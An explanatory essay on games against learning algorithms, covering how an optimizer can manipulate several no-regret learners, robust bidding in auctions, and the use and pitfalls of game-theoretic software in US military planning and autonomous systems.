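A marketplace owner who deals with many learning sellers is an optimizer facing several learners. Against a single learner without swap regret, an optimizer can secure roughly its Stackelberg value and can't get more in the long run. Neither guarantee holds with a second learner, because the learners also respond to each other.

### What the optimizer can still secure

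With one learner, the Stackelberg value assumes that the learner best-responds to the optimizer's mix. With several, each learner's best response also depends on what the other learners play. In *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, D'Andrea (2022) therefore assumes that the learners respond to the optimizer's mix with a Nash equilibrium among themselves. If there are several equilibria, the optimistic Stackelberg value assumes the learners play the one that is best for the optimizer, and the pessimistic value assumes they play the worst.

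D'Andrea shows that the optimizer can fall short of both. In the examples, two learners each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The optimizer has only one action, so it can't influence them. Suppose it earns 1 when both learners choose B and 0 when both choose A. Its optimistic value is then 1. But if both learners start with A, they have no regret and can keep choosing it, so the optimizer earns 0 in every round.

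Now suppose the optimizer's payoffs are as follows:

| | Learner 2 plays A | Learner 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Learner 1 plays B | −1 | 0 |

The learners have three equilibria: both play A, both play B, or both mix evenly. The optimizer averages 0 in each, so its pessimistic value is 0. D'Andrea constructs two learners without swap regret who cycle forever through AA, BB and BA, which gives the optimizer an average of −1/3. Learner 1 plays A only when learner 2 does. In learner 1's two B rounds, learner 2 plays A once and B once, so learner 1 would gain nothing by replacing either action. The same holds for learner 2 with A and B reversed.

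Two players who mix independently could not produce this pattern. The learners can, because they both see the same history and their rules respond to it. The result is a correlated equilibrium, and D'Andrea builds the new benchmark from this concept. If the optimizer plays the mix $y$ and $\mathrm{CE}(y)$ is the set of correlated equilibria among the learners in response, the correlated Stackelberg value is

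$$v_{\text{corr}}=\max_y\ \min_{\Phi\in \mathrm{CE}(y)} u_0(\Phi,y),$$

where $u_0$ is the optimizer's payoff. To secure this value, the optimizer plays the best $y$ in every round. Its actual moves average out to $y$, so the play of learners without swap regret approaches the set $\mathrm{CE}(y)$, and the optimizer gets at least the worst payoff in that set. If the learners only have low external regret, the same argument works with coarse correlated equilibria. That set is larger, so the guaranteed payoff may be lower.

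In the game above, the correlated value is exactly −1/3, so no pair of learners without swap regret could hold the optimizer to a lower average payoff in the long run. D'Andrea's learners follow a rule that allows any action when a learner has no regret, and D'Andrea deliberately chooses actions that hurt the optimizer in those cases. The examples therefore disprove a guarantee but don't show how typical learners behave. The free choice of actions can also help the optimizer. If its payoffs had the opposite signs, the same cycle would earn it 1/3 a round, more than it would get in any equilibrium among the learners.

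### An opponent who profits by alternating

In these examples the optimizer had nothing to decide. Collina and colleagues give an example in which the optimizer gains by changing its play over time. The optimizer and two learners each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learners choose different numbers. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's algorithm, so each has vanishing swap regret against any opponents.

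The learners have the same payoffs and see the same moves by the optimizer, so they always play 1 with the same probability $p$. They draw their actions separately, and therefore differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)=\tfrac12-2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The optimizer does best when $p$ is one half. It can keep $p$ close to that by playing 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, because neither action ever gets more than one play ahead. Over $T$ rounds it averages at least $1/2-1/(8T)$.

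No fixed mix of actions does as well. Suppose the optimizer flips a fair coin to choose its action in each of 10,000 rounds. Near the end, it will typically have played one action about 100 times more than the other. Both learners then choose the same action with probability about 0.62, so they differ in only 47% of rounds. A biased coin makes them lean even further towards the same action.

Collina and colleagues prove that alternating beats every fixed mix by at least about six millionths of a point a round once the game lasts more than about 21,000 rounds. This is enough to make the two learners jointly manipulable, because the difference doesn't vanish in long games. The proof uses loose bounds, and a rough calculation for a fair coin puts the true difference at about 0.016 points a round, which is still small. Each learner averages about 1/2, its security level, against either plan,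 so the learners lose almost nothing.

Against a single learner, the optimizer can get the reply it wants by slightly changing the probabilities in its mixed strategy. Here it wants one learner to play 0 and the other to play 1. Both actions are equally good replies to an even mix, but any uneven mix makes both learners prefer the same action. The optimizer can get part of the benefit of splitting them by alternating instead.

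### A protocol for learning together

Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that are jointly non-manipulable in any finite game, as long as all the learners use them. Each learner also has vanishing swap regret.

The construction starts from a target set. For every mix the optimizer could play, the learners find the Nash equilibria they could play among themselves in response. Each mix, combined with one of these equilibria, gives the frequency of every joint action. The target set contains all such lists of frequencies and their averages. No learner has swap regret at any point in the set, since each one best-responds in every equilibrium.

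The learners then have to keep average play close to this set without knowing what the optimizer will do. They keep a running discrepancy $U$, which has one entry for each joint action and starts at zero. An entry is positive if actual play has put more weight on that joint action than the target points chosen so far. Each round has four steps:

1. The learners set up an auxiliary game. Their own payoffs stay the same, but an imaginary optimizer replaces the real one, and its payoff for each joint action is that action's entry in $U$.
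2. Each learner computes the same Nash equilibrium of this game, which consists of a mix $\tilde y$ for the imaginary optimizer and a mix for each learner. Call the learners' mixes together $q$.
3. The learners play $q$, each drawing its own action independently.
4. They see the real optimizer's action $c$, add the frequencies from $c$ and $q$ to $U$, and subtract those from $\tilde y$ and $q$.

In the matching game, suppose the equilibrium in round 1 has everyone playing 0, but the real optimizer plays 1. The discrepancy is then +1 for "optimizer 1, learners 0" and −1 for "everyone 0". In round 2, one equilibrium has everyone playing 1. If the real optimizer plays 0, the discrepancy also becomes +1 for "optimizer 0, learners 1" and −1 for "everyone 1". In round 3, the imaginary optimizer therefore wants to mismatch the learners, while they want to match it. One equilibrium has everyone mixing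 evenly between 0 and 1, which is a sensible reply to an opponent who keeps mismatching the learners.

The method works because of two properties of the equilibrium. The learners best-respond to $\tilde y$ and to each other, so $\tilde y$ and $q$ together form a point in the target set. And $\tilde y$ is the imaginary optimizer's best reply to $q$, so no action of the real optimizer can score higher on $U$. The amount added to $U$ in each round therefore never points in the direction in which $U$ already points. By the same geometry as Pythagoras' theorem,

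$$\|U_{t+1}\|^2\le \|U_t\|^2+2.$$

After $T$ rounds, the length of $U$ is at most $\sqrt{2T}$. Dividing by $T$ shows that average play is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of the target set, whatever the optimizer does. This bound is 0.1 after 200 rounds and 0.01 after 20,000. In the matching game, which has eight joint actions, a distance of 0.01 changes a player's average payoff by less than 0.03.

The optimizer might be able to reach some parts of the target set only by varying its play, so staying near the set isn't quite enough. The full protocol therefore lets the optimizer choose from a list of approximate equilibria that the learners agreed on in advance, each with its own frequency of one particular optimizer action. During the first $T^{2/3}$ rounds, the learners play fixed actions and measure how often the optimizer uses that action. They then play the equilibrium that matches the frequency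 they observed. If the optimizer's later moves stop fitting the corresponding mix, the learners return to the basic method. The optimizer's highest payoff over the target set always occurs at one of these equilibrium responses, and the optimizer can now get nearly that payoff with a single fixed mix.

Joint non-manipulability makes an optimizer's best plan simple, but not necessarily less profitable. In the matching game, the optimizer can use the opening rounds to select the equilibrium in which one learner always plays 0 and the other always plays 1. It then earns nearly 1 a round in the long run, about twice what it earned by alternating against Blum and Mansour's algorithm. The learners still average about 1/2.

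The full protocol also learns much more slowly than the basic method. Its bound on regret per round shrinks like $1/\log T$, which is about 0.07 for a million rounds and 0.04 for a trillion. The $\sqrt{2/T}$ bound applies only to the basic method.

### Why the calculation is hard to avoid

The basic method has to find a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is PPAD-hard in general. Collina and colleagues prove that no design can avoid this difficulty in all games.

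Any two-player game can be extended by making its players the learners and adding an optimizer whose actions don't affect them. In each round, the optimizer either does nothing and gets a payoff of 0, or names a learner and an action. If it names a learner and an action, its payoff is the amount that learner would have gained by switching to that action, which is negative if the learner would have lost by switching.

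Suppose two learners play rock-paper-scissors with each other. The first plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while the second plays all three equally often. The second learner could gain 0.25 a round by switching to paper, so the optimizer names that switch and earns 0.25. The proof assumes that the optimizer sees the learners' current probabilities before it acts, so it can always name the most profitable switch. Its expected payoff therefore equals the largest gain that either learner could make by deviating alone, which is zero only if the learners are playing a Nash equilibrium.

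An optimizer that uses a fixed mix earns almost nothing here. If the learners have low external regret, no fixed switch would have gained them much over the whole game. If they are also jointly non-manipulable, an optimizer that names a new switch each round can't do much better.

Suppose the opponent's average payoff is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the learners' largest possible gain from deviating also averages at most $\varepsilon$, so in a randomly chosen round it is at most $2\varepsilon$ with probability at least one half. Anyone could therefore find an approximate equilibrium by simulating the learners and checking a random round. The probability that ten independent simulations all fail is less than 1 in 1,000.

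So if learners with these guarantees could act quickly in every game and needed only a moderate number of rounds, they would give us a fast way to approximate equilibria in every two-player game. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists. The proof concerns algorithms that must work in all games, so the equilibria in a particular marketplace may still be easy to compute.

### What the learners must know and agree on

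The protocol requires each learner to know all the learners' payoffs, though not the optimizer's. Each learner must also see the optimizer's action after every round and know the number of rounds in advance. The learners must agree on a rule for choosing between equilibria so that they all compute the same one, and every learner has to follow the protocol. In a marketplace, the sellers would need to know each other's profits, which competitors usually keep secret.

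If one learner defects, the others lose the joint guarantee, but each can still keep its own swap regret low. Collina and colleagues add a test for this purpose. Each learner plays a random action instead of its prescribed mix in a small share of rounds, for example 10% in a game of 10,000 rounds. This lets it estimate from its own payoffs what each action would have earned, and therefore how much it could have gained by swapping actions. It compares that gain with what it would expect if everyone complied. If the running difference becomes too large, it switches permanently to a version of Blum and Mansour's algorithm that needs only its own payoffs.

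When everyone complies, the probability of any false alarm is at most $1/(3(T+1)^2)$. The test doesn't identify who defected, and it can miss a defection that hardly changes a learner's possible gains from swapping. Such a defection adds little to that learner's regret, but it may still help the optimizer.

The problem would be much easier if the learners shared random numbers that the optimizer couldn't see, because they could then act as a single player and the theory for one learner would apply. In Farina's game with two teammates and an adversary, a shared secret coin doubles the payoff the teammates can guarantee. Alternating between heads and tails together doesn't achieve this, because an opponent who sees the history can predict the next move.

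Collina and colleagues use almost the same game to show why standard theory doesn't carry over directly to several learners. In 1956 David Blackwell worked out when a player can force its average results into a target set. If there is one learner and the set is convex, the learner only needs a good reply to every mix of actions the opponent might use. The two teammates have such replies, because they win at least half the time if both choose the side the adversary uses more often. But they have to choose before they know which side that is, and if they randomize separately they can't guarantee winning more than 1/4 of the time. Blackwell's theorem also has a second condition, which is equivalent to the first when there is one learner. For each direction in which the average could leave the set, it requires a single choice that works against every action of the opponent. Collina and colleagues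 prove that this version remains correct for several independent learners.

A shared secret coin would also remove the obstacle in the hardness proof. The learners could use it to play a correlated equilibrium in each round, which fast algorithms can find and which would hold that optimizer to 0. But sellers may not trust each other enough to share random numbers, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share.

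These results come from a 2026 preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check them. According to the preprint, ChatGPT 5.6 produced the first version of the algorithm, including the key ideas, and the authors then simplified it. The proof of the $\sqrt{2/T}$ bound takes a few lines, but the analysis of the full protocol is much longer.

### Auctions with several learning buyers

Auctions are an easier case, because researchers can assume that the seller wants revenue and that buyers can stay out by bidding zero. The natural benchmark is the optimal auction that Roger Myerson described in 1981. It earns the highest expected revenue of any auction in which buyers do best by bidding their true values and never lose by taking part. Suppose two buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In Myerson's auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid or a minimum price of 0.5,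 whichever is higher. The seller earns about 0.42 a round on average, while the higher of the two values averages about 0.67.

Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can take nearly the full value of every item from one mean-based buyer, and they called the case of several learning buyers the most natural next question. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. In the example, the seller's revenue could approach 0.67 a round. No-regret buyers can't pay more than this in the long run, because they would have done better by bidding zero in every round.

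The seller divides the game into long phases. In the first half of a phase, it runs an ordinary second-price auction, and the bids that buyers use build up high total profits. In the second half, it adds surcharges that cancel these profits, but the buyers keep making the same bids because those bids still have the highest totals. With several buyers, the seller also has to find out who values the item most, so it must lead buyers with different values to different bids in every phase. The researchers call the auction "fairly impractical" because it relies on luring buyers into bidding far above their values. Buyers who never do that would avoid this trap. With only one such buyer, the seller's best auction is a simple one with a minimum price that falls over time, but the researchers found that this isn't always best with several.

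Buyers can also protect themselves by using a different learning algorithm. In *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) describe a bidding strategy by the probability of each possible bid, given how the buyer's value varies. This makes the buyer's expected profit concave, so gradient ascent, which takes small steps uphill, leads towards the best strategy. They prove that if all buyers use a suitable version of gradient ascent, the seller's total revenue over $T$ auctions exceeds that of Myerson's auction by at most an amount of order $\sqrt T$. Regret is also of order $\sqrt T$, compared with $T^{7/8}$ for the earlier robust algorithm of Braverman and colleagues. Over a million auctions, ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 instead of about 178,000. The protection is useful in practice because advertising platforms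 often know the bidding algorithms in detail and sometimes design them.

Kumar and colleagues attributed much of the robustness to a detail of gradient ascent. Their version returns to a permitted strategy after every step, and so forgets some of the past, while a closely related version that keeps the full running total is mean-based. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* shows that the way of describing the strategy matters more. Any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights, gives the same kind of protection if it works with the probabilities of bids and learns from the gradient of the buyer's profit. If all $n$ buyers do this,

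$$\text{total revenue}\ \le\ T\cdot\text{Myerson's revenue}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the regret bound of buyer $i$'s algorithm. The proof compares each buyer's strategy with always bidding zero. When regret is measured with the gradients, the buyers' combined regret for not bidding zero in a given round equals the seller's revenue minus the revenue of a related auction in which truthful bidding is best. That auction can't earn more than Myerson's, so any excess revenue has to show up as regret. For two buyers with 100 possible bids using multiplicative weights for a million rounds, the excess is of order 0.004 a round.

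The seller may change the auction rules every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. Each buyer must know the distribution of its own values and see what every possible bid would have won and cost. Buyers don't need to know each other's payoffs or compute an equilibrium.

Learning from gradients is essential to the result. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single buyer has negative ordinary regret, yet the seller earns more than Myerson's revenue by a fixed amount per round. The paper also shows how a buyer who doesn't know the distribution of its own values can estimate it from past values and keep the protection, and suggests that the technique could extend to several buyers.

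All these caps apply only to revenue from selling single items. A marketplace owner who also wants to promote its own products has a different objective. For such objectives, the protocol of Collina and colleagues is the first with a guarantee for several learners, who must know each other's payoffs and compute equilibria.

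## Military planning modelled as a game

All the guarantees described so far assume a game whose players, actions and payoffs are already defined. Poker comes with written rules, and an auction nearly does. In military planning, someone has to define the players, actions and payoffs before any software can solve the game.

Officers have long used games to plan. In a wargame, one team commands its own side, called Blue, another plays the adversary, called Red, and an umpire or a simulation determines what happens when they meet. Each side's plan is called a course of action. According to slides on *WarMatrix*, a U.S. Air Force project to modernize this process, one wargame takes 12 to 18 months, and its plans and results rest on qualitative judgement. At that pace, planners can compare only a few courses of action.

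In December 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory awarded a contract worth up to \$2.7 million for computational game theory. According to the project's abstract, in HigherGov's *Computational Game Theory AI Solution with a Clear Air Force Stakeholder Need*, most military settings are games with hidden information, but planners don't treat them that way. They instead rely on simulations, tabletop exercises or gut feeling, and explore both sides' options poorly.

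### What armed forces ask of the software

The most explicit request is a 2026 topic in the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small companies to develop technology for federal agencies. Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026) lists its release on May 6, opening on May 27 and deadline on June 24. Applicants needed a mature prototype and measured results against expert human teams. According to Govly's *SBIR Solicitation*, the sponsor is the Strategic Capabilities Office, so the request comes from the Office of the Secretary rather than a single military service.

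The topic text, as G2Xchange reproduces it, calls for software that computes approximate Nash equilibria in large zero-sum games with hidden information. The software should learn strategies for Blue and Red at the same time, by self-play in detailed simulations. The sponsors want this because human planners examine only a "vanishingly small fraction" of the possible plans, and because ordinary machine learning would need data on future wars, which doesn't exist. The software should also run on ordinary workstations, handle anything from one aircraft to thousands of units, and have a usable plan ready whenever someone stops it. The plans must consist of components that officers recognize, so that a commander can see the reasons for a recommendation.

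If Blue and Red have exactly opposed aims, an equilibrium plan guarantees Blue the value of the game against every Red plan in the model, including plans no officer has thought of. The sponsors can therefore ask for software that assumes nothing about Red's tactics, though it must still assume that Red's aims are the opposite of Blue's. The value may also be low, since a badly outnumbered force can play its equilibrium strategy perfectly and still lose most of the time.

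The most important test of military planning software is whether it defeats experienced red teams, but this doesn't measure how exploitable the software is. KataGo was far stronger than any human Go player when it lost to an adversary that amateurs can beat. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Over 50 scenarios, Blue's plans won 92% of simulated wargames when Red had a single response and 82% when Red could choose the best of several. On a separate measure of advantage, Blue's score fell from 0.516 against one candidate response to 0.490 against the best of four and 0.479 against the best of 16. The score was still falling at 16 candidates, so Blue's worst case is probably lower.

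In 2020 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced an earlier programme, Gamebreaker, to find weaknesses in the games themselves. Designers of modern strategy games try to give every player a fair chance, and Gamebreaker's contractors were to build programs that find the unfair advantages designers have missed. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* describes a \$1 million contract under which Northrop Grumman worked with Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial simulator of air and naval combat. The programme's manager, Dan Javorsek, hoped that methods for measuring balance in commercial games could later be used to create imbalance in the simulated wargames that train US forces.

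The Army also helped fund Pluribus, the poker program that beat professionals at six-player tables. According to the U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019), the Army and the National Science Foundation paid for the mathematical modelling, while Facebook paid for the work specific to poker. Purush Iyer of the Army Research Office called the research extremely relevant to military problems with several parties, such as cybersecurity. Pluribus had no guarantee because it played against several opponents. The 2026 topic specifies zero-sum games between Blue and Red, for which a guarantee exists, but such a model cannot represent allies or neutral states with aims of their own.

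In May 2026, DARPA opened a larger effort, the *DISCORD* programme, to produce a "tactics engine" that combines live sensor data with simulation and offers commanders a portfolio of different strategies that adversaries can't predict. Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for AI-Driven Tactical Decision Support (DISCORD Program)* (2026) lists game theory among several methods and gives the programme 24 months. Variety alone doesn't make a player hard to exploit, though. The rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time uses all three actions and still loses an average of 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays paper. In July 2026, Special Operations Command asked for software that computes game-theoretic plans for both Blue and Red and coordinates at least 200 drones, according to Sweetspot's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026).

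### A crisis scored as a contest

The zero-sum assumption fits worst when the same outcome can hurt both sides. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, DARPA planned to use game theory in its earlier COMPASS programme for "gray-zone" activity, meaning hostile acts short of open war. In such a conflict, both sides usually want to gain ground but avoid war.

Suppose two sides in a crisis each choose whether to press or yield:

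| | Side 2 presses | Side 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 presses | −10, −10 | 2, −2 |
| Side 1 yields | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Now suppose a planner scores each outcome only by the difference between the sides. For side 1, the scores are:

| | Side 2 presses | Side 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 presses | 0 | 4 |
| Side 1 yields | −4 | 0 |

This is a zero-sum game, and pressing scores 4 more than yielding whatever the other side does. Always pressing is therefore the only equilibrium strategy, and its exploitability is zero. If both sides use such a planner, both press and each loses 10. Each planner solves its game correctly, but the game leaves out this loss because the planner subtracts one side's loss from the other's, and equal losses cancel.

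In the true game, suppose side 2 presses with probability $p$. Side 1 then averages $-10p+2(1-p)=2-12p$ by pressing and $-2p$ by yielding. These are equal when $p=0.2$. By symmetry, there is an equilibrium in which each side presses one time in five. Both press in 4% of crises, exactly one presses in 32%, and both yield in 64%. When only one side presses, each side is equally likely to be the one that gains 2, so those cases cancel out. Each side's average payoff is therefore

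$$0.04\times(-10)=-0.4.$$

The planners that score the difference lose 25 times as much. The true game also has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which one side always presses and the other always yields.

Tests against sensible opponents might not reveal the fault. An opponent who knows the true payoffs and sees that the planner always presses will yield, because losing 2 is better than losing 10. The planner then gains 2 every time and looks excellent. It does badly only against another planner like itself or an opponent who refuses to yield.

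Playing the mixed equilibrium does not protect a side either. A side that follows it presses one time in five, and loses 3.6 on average if the other side always presses. A side can guarantee that it loses no more than 2 by always yielding, and no strategy guarantees a better result.

Scoring the difference between payoffs does no harm when their total is constant, and it can be a reasonable approximation for a search or a chase. The public text of the 2026 topic doesn't specify how contractors should set the payoffs, so the example describes a risk rather than a known fault in any system.

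### The hostility game

*Parallel Algorithm for Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Stochastic Games* (Ganzfried, Laughlin and Morefield, 2019) models a naval confrontation without assuming that one side's loss is the other's gain. The scenario is based on disputes over freedom of navigation in the South China Sea. One Blue ship faces three Red vessels: a warship, a security ship and an auxiliary vessel. DARPA funded the research, and a domain expert helped design the game and set its numerical values.

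In each round, every player chooses one of 7 to 10 actions, such as staying on course, moving closer or trying to force the other ship aside. Each action has a chance of winning the confrontation outright, and that chance depends on whether Blue's choice counters Red's. Each action also adds to a running total of hostility. For example, the warship's attempt to force Blue aside adds 25 to the total. It succeeds 15% of the time if Blue counters it and 30% of the time if Blue doesn't. The most aggressive actions add 100 each.

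The game ends in one of three ways. If Blue wins, it gets 100 and every Red vessel gets −100. If Red wins, Blue gets −100 and every Red vessel gets 100. If the hostility total reaches 300 before either side wins, fighting breaks out and all four players get −200. The hostility total is all the players need to know about the past, so the game has one state for each total from 0 to 300, plus one for each side's victory.

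The researchers' algorithm alternates between solving single rounds and revising its estimates of what comes later:

1. It assigns each player a value for being in each state, starting at zero.
2. It treats each state as a one-round game in which the payoff for continuing is the value of the next state, and looks for an equilibrium by fictitious play.
3. It calculates what every state would be worth if all players followed these strategies for the rest of the game.
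4. It repeats the process with the new values.

No theorem guarantees that this works with four players, but the researchers checked the result by computing each player's exact best response to the other three. With enough fictitious play in each state, the most any player could gain by deviating alone fell to about 0.01, compared with payoffs of 100 for a win and −200 for fighting. This gain didn't fall steadily, and in some runs it jumped above 20 at the sixth repetition. The calculation ran on a laptop. A simpler method, which updated each state's value only from the previous values of the states that could follow it, never converged.

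In reality, each side knows things about its own forces that the others don't. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information* (Ganzfried, 2020) models this by giving each player a private strength of 1 or 2, with equal probability. An action that succeeds with probability $p$ between equals succeeds with probability $p^{\,t_r/t_b}$ when a Blue ship of strength $t_b$ takes it against a Red vessel of strength $t_r$. A 25% chance becomes 50% for a strong Blue ship against a weak vessel, and about 6% for a weak Blue ship against a strong one.

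A player's actions can now reveal something about its strength, so what the others believe depends on how the game has gone. Hostility can only rise, so the new algorithm solves the states in order, from the lowest total to the highest, and updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule as it goes. The first version left an error of 5.472. A second version, which kept separate values for each of the 16 combinations of strengths, reduced it to 0.903:

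| Player | Average payoff | Best payoff found by deviating alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue ship | −92.84 | −92.78 | 0.06 |
| Red warship | 9.68 | 10.58 | 0.90 |
| Red security ship | 9.68 | 10.22 | 0.54 |
| Red auxiliary vessel | 9.68 | 10.13 | 0.45 |

Checking the result is much harder when strengths are private, because a player who considers deviating has to keep track of its beliefs about the other three. To make this manageable, Ganzfried cut the hostility limit from 300 to 150 and ignored very unlikely changes of state, so the check is approximate. For a weak security ship, the computed best response earned −2.04, less than the −1.92 earned by the strategy being tested. A true best response can't do worse than the strategy it replaces, so the real gains may be somewhat larger than those in the table.

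### What a small error leaves out

Strategies with an error of only 0.9 can still lead to terrible results for everyone. The game can end in only three ways, so we can calculate how often each occurs from the average payoffs in the table. In this near-equilibrium, Blue wins about 14% of the time, Red wins about 65%, and fighting, the worst result for all four players, breaks out in the remaining 21%. Blue does only slightly better than if it lost every time.

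The error also doesn't limit how much the other players can lower Blue's average payoff. The payoffs of Blue and any one Red vessel add up to zero if either side wins, but to −400 if fighting breaks out. So if a Red vessel changes its strategy in a way that makes fighting 10 percentage points more likely but leaves its own average payoff the same, Blue's average payoff falls by 40.

The analysis also leaves out joint changes of strategy. The three Red vessels have identical payoffs, so they have good reason to work together, and ships of one country would normally share a commander, but the model assumes that they choose independently. Ganzfried and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, and add that a single Red commander would turn the game into a two-player zero-sum one, which is far easier to solve. However, the two-player game would not be zero-sum with the paper's payoffs,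 because both sides lose 200 if fighting breaks out.

Making the game zero-sum by scoring Blue's payoff minus Red's would repeat the mistake in the crisis example. A Blue victory would then count as 200, a Red victory as −200 and fighting as 0. In Ganzfried's near-equilibrium, this difference averages about −103. A planner that looked only at this number would regard guaranteed fighting as a large improvement, although it would lower Blue's actual payoff from −93 to −200.

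Ganzfried and colleagues note that there may also be other equilibria with different payoffs. An adversary may be following one of those. In the crisis example, if each side follows the equilibrium in which it presses and the other yields, both press.

Then there are the payoffs themselves. If every payoff in a model is within $\delta$ of the true one, and no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ in the model by deviating alone, then no player can gain more than

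$$\varepsilon+2\delta$$

in reality. If the expert's payoffs in the hostility game were off by up to 10 points, this limit would rise from 0.01 to about 20, even with every probability correct. Nobody can measure very precisely what a naval clash would cost each country, so improving $\varepsilon$ from 0.25 to 0.01 makes little practical difference.

Suppose both sides in the crisis example believe they would each lose 5 in a clash, when they would really lose 10. In the mixed equilibrium, each side then presses with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. Both sides press in 16% of crises instead of 4%, and each loses 1.6 on average instead of 0.4. The error measured in the mistaken model would still be zero.

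Ganzfried and colleagues suggest replacing fixed numbers with a probability distribution over several possible versions of the game. This would help if the true game were among them, but an expert would have to supply the distribution too. Another option is to rely less on such probabilities. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026), three Blue agents play capture-the-flag against two Red agents and don't know at first which of three corridors leads to the flag. Blue can assume odds for each corridor and maximize its average result, or it can limit its regret, which is how much better it could have done had it known the right corridor. Each definition of a rational Blue team leads to a different equilibrium, robust in its own way.

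### The case for these tools

A flawed game model may still be better than a model that ignores other players. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, argues that most existing AI systems act as if they were the only decision-makers and treat everything they didn't cause as chance. Such a system can find the shortest path to an objective, but not the safest one if an adversary can choose which paths to make dangerous. If it attributes changes in the adversary's position to chance, it will not recognize that the adversary has changed plans.

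The article proposes that machines working alongside soldiers should estimate what teammates, commanders and adversaries want and know, build a game from these estimates, and solve it. Some useful behaviour would follow without special rules. The best strategy may include moving to a vantage point or asking a teammate when the adversary's location is uncertain, and staying hidden when the adversary is unsure where the machine is. Planners often consider only an adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, while a game solver could in principle evaluate every possible course.

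Military use of game theory also predates the recent programmes. In the 1950s Rufus Isaacs used it to work out how a missile should chase an aircraft that evades as well as possible. The US Navy later based doctrine on a similar game, in which a surface ship tries to keep a submarine under surveillance for as long as possible and the submarine tries to escape as soon as possible. The two sides' aims are opposed, and both know the vessels' speeds and turning rates, according to the article. The US Army says research it funded has also helped the US Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration and the Los Angeles Metro schedule their resources.

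These successes don't carry over automatically to a campaign or a diplomatic crisis, where the aims are mixed and much of what matters is unknown. The Australian article itself warns of the "ludic fallacy", drawing conclusions about the world from a game that leaves out too much of it, and acknowledges the failures of self-play in games that mix conflict and cooperation. Its proposed framework has not been tested as a working system.

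A more detailed simulation helps only if the details are right. DARPA's 2025 research topic *Improving Battle Planning Through AI* covers fast simplified models for judging the results of courses of action, across diplomacy, economics and intelligence as well as combat. When a prospective applicant asked how the agency would measure accuracy, DARPA (2025) answered that it would compare the models with the simulations or data sets they came from. That is a sensible test of the simplification, but a model that perfectly copied a wrong simulation would still be rated fully accurate.

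Searching many plans makes such errors more dangerous, because an error in Blue's favour makes a plan look better than it is. Suppose one plan in 1,000 does very well only because of a fault in the simulator. A team that tries ten plans at random has about a 1% chance of trying one of these, while software that searches thousands of plans for the best result will almost certainly recommend one. Gamebreaker's programs were supposed to find surprising advantages in a simulator, and someone would have had to check whether each advantage also existed outside it.

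This check is easier when officers use the software to find flaws in a plan than when they use it to certify one. If the software finds a Red response that defeats Blue's plan, officers can examine that response step by step and judge whether real forces could carry it out. To rely on a claim that no Red response works, they would have to trust the entire model. DARPA's completed COMBAT programme was intended to expose flaws in plans. According to DARPA's *Constructive Machine Learning Battles with Adversary Tactics*, its software was to generate the behaviour of a simulated Red brigade that adapts to Blue, to push Blue's officers to develop new tactics.

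## Autonomous military systems that an adversary can observe

An autonomous weapon acts on its own calculations, often in view of the adversary, whereas a planning tool's mistakes take effect only if an officer approves the plan. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

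NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised US doctrine in which AI may initiate actions while people monitor it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that its AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

An adversary who watched an autonomous weapon for long enough might learn to exploit it, as researchers learned to exploit KataGo. The argument that this will happen has five premises:

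1. The adversary sees enough encounters to find a pattern.
2. The pattern lasts long enough to be worth exploiting.
3. The adversary can work out a response.
4. The response is worth its cost when lives and expensive equipment are at stake.
5. The operator can't correct the fault in time.

If each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five hold. The real chances depend heavily on the weapon.

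In a simple game, an autonomous patrol boat searches either the north or the south of a strait each night, and an intruder crosses on one side. The patrol catches the intruder if they choose the same side. If the patrol chose each side equally often, intruders would get through half the time. But this patrol has learned to go north on 70% of nights, so an intruder who knows this can get through 70% of the time by crossing in the south.

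### Seeing enough encounters

An observer needs about 36 nights on average to get 20-to-1 evidence that the patrol goes north 70% of the time rather than 50%. If the patrol always went north, five nights would be enough.

These numbers are for an observer who already suspects the right habit. Without such a guess, modelling a poker player took from a thousand observations to a million hands. Few weapons are used in combat that often, and an observer in a war sees only part of what happens.

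An adversary can avoid much of this work by capturing, buying or stealing a copy of the system and practising against it in private. A large fleet running the same software also gives the adversary many encounters to learn from in a short time. Because an adversary can often choose when to approach a defensive system, it partly controls how much it learns.

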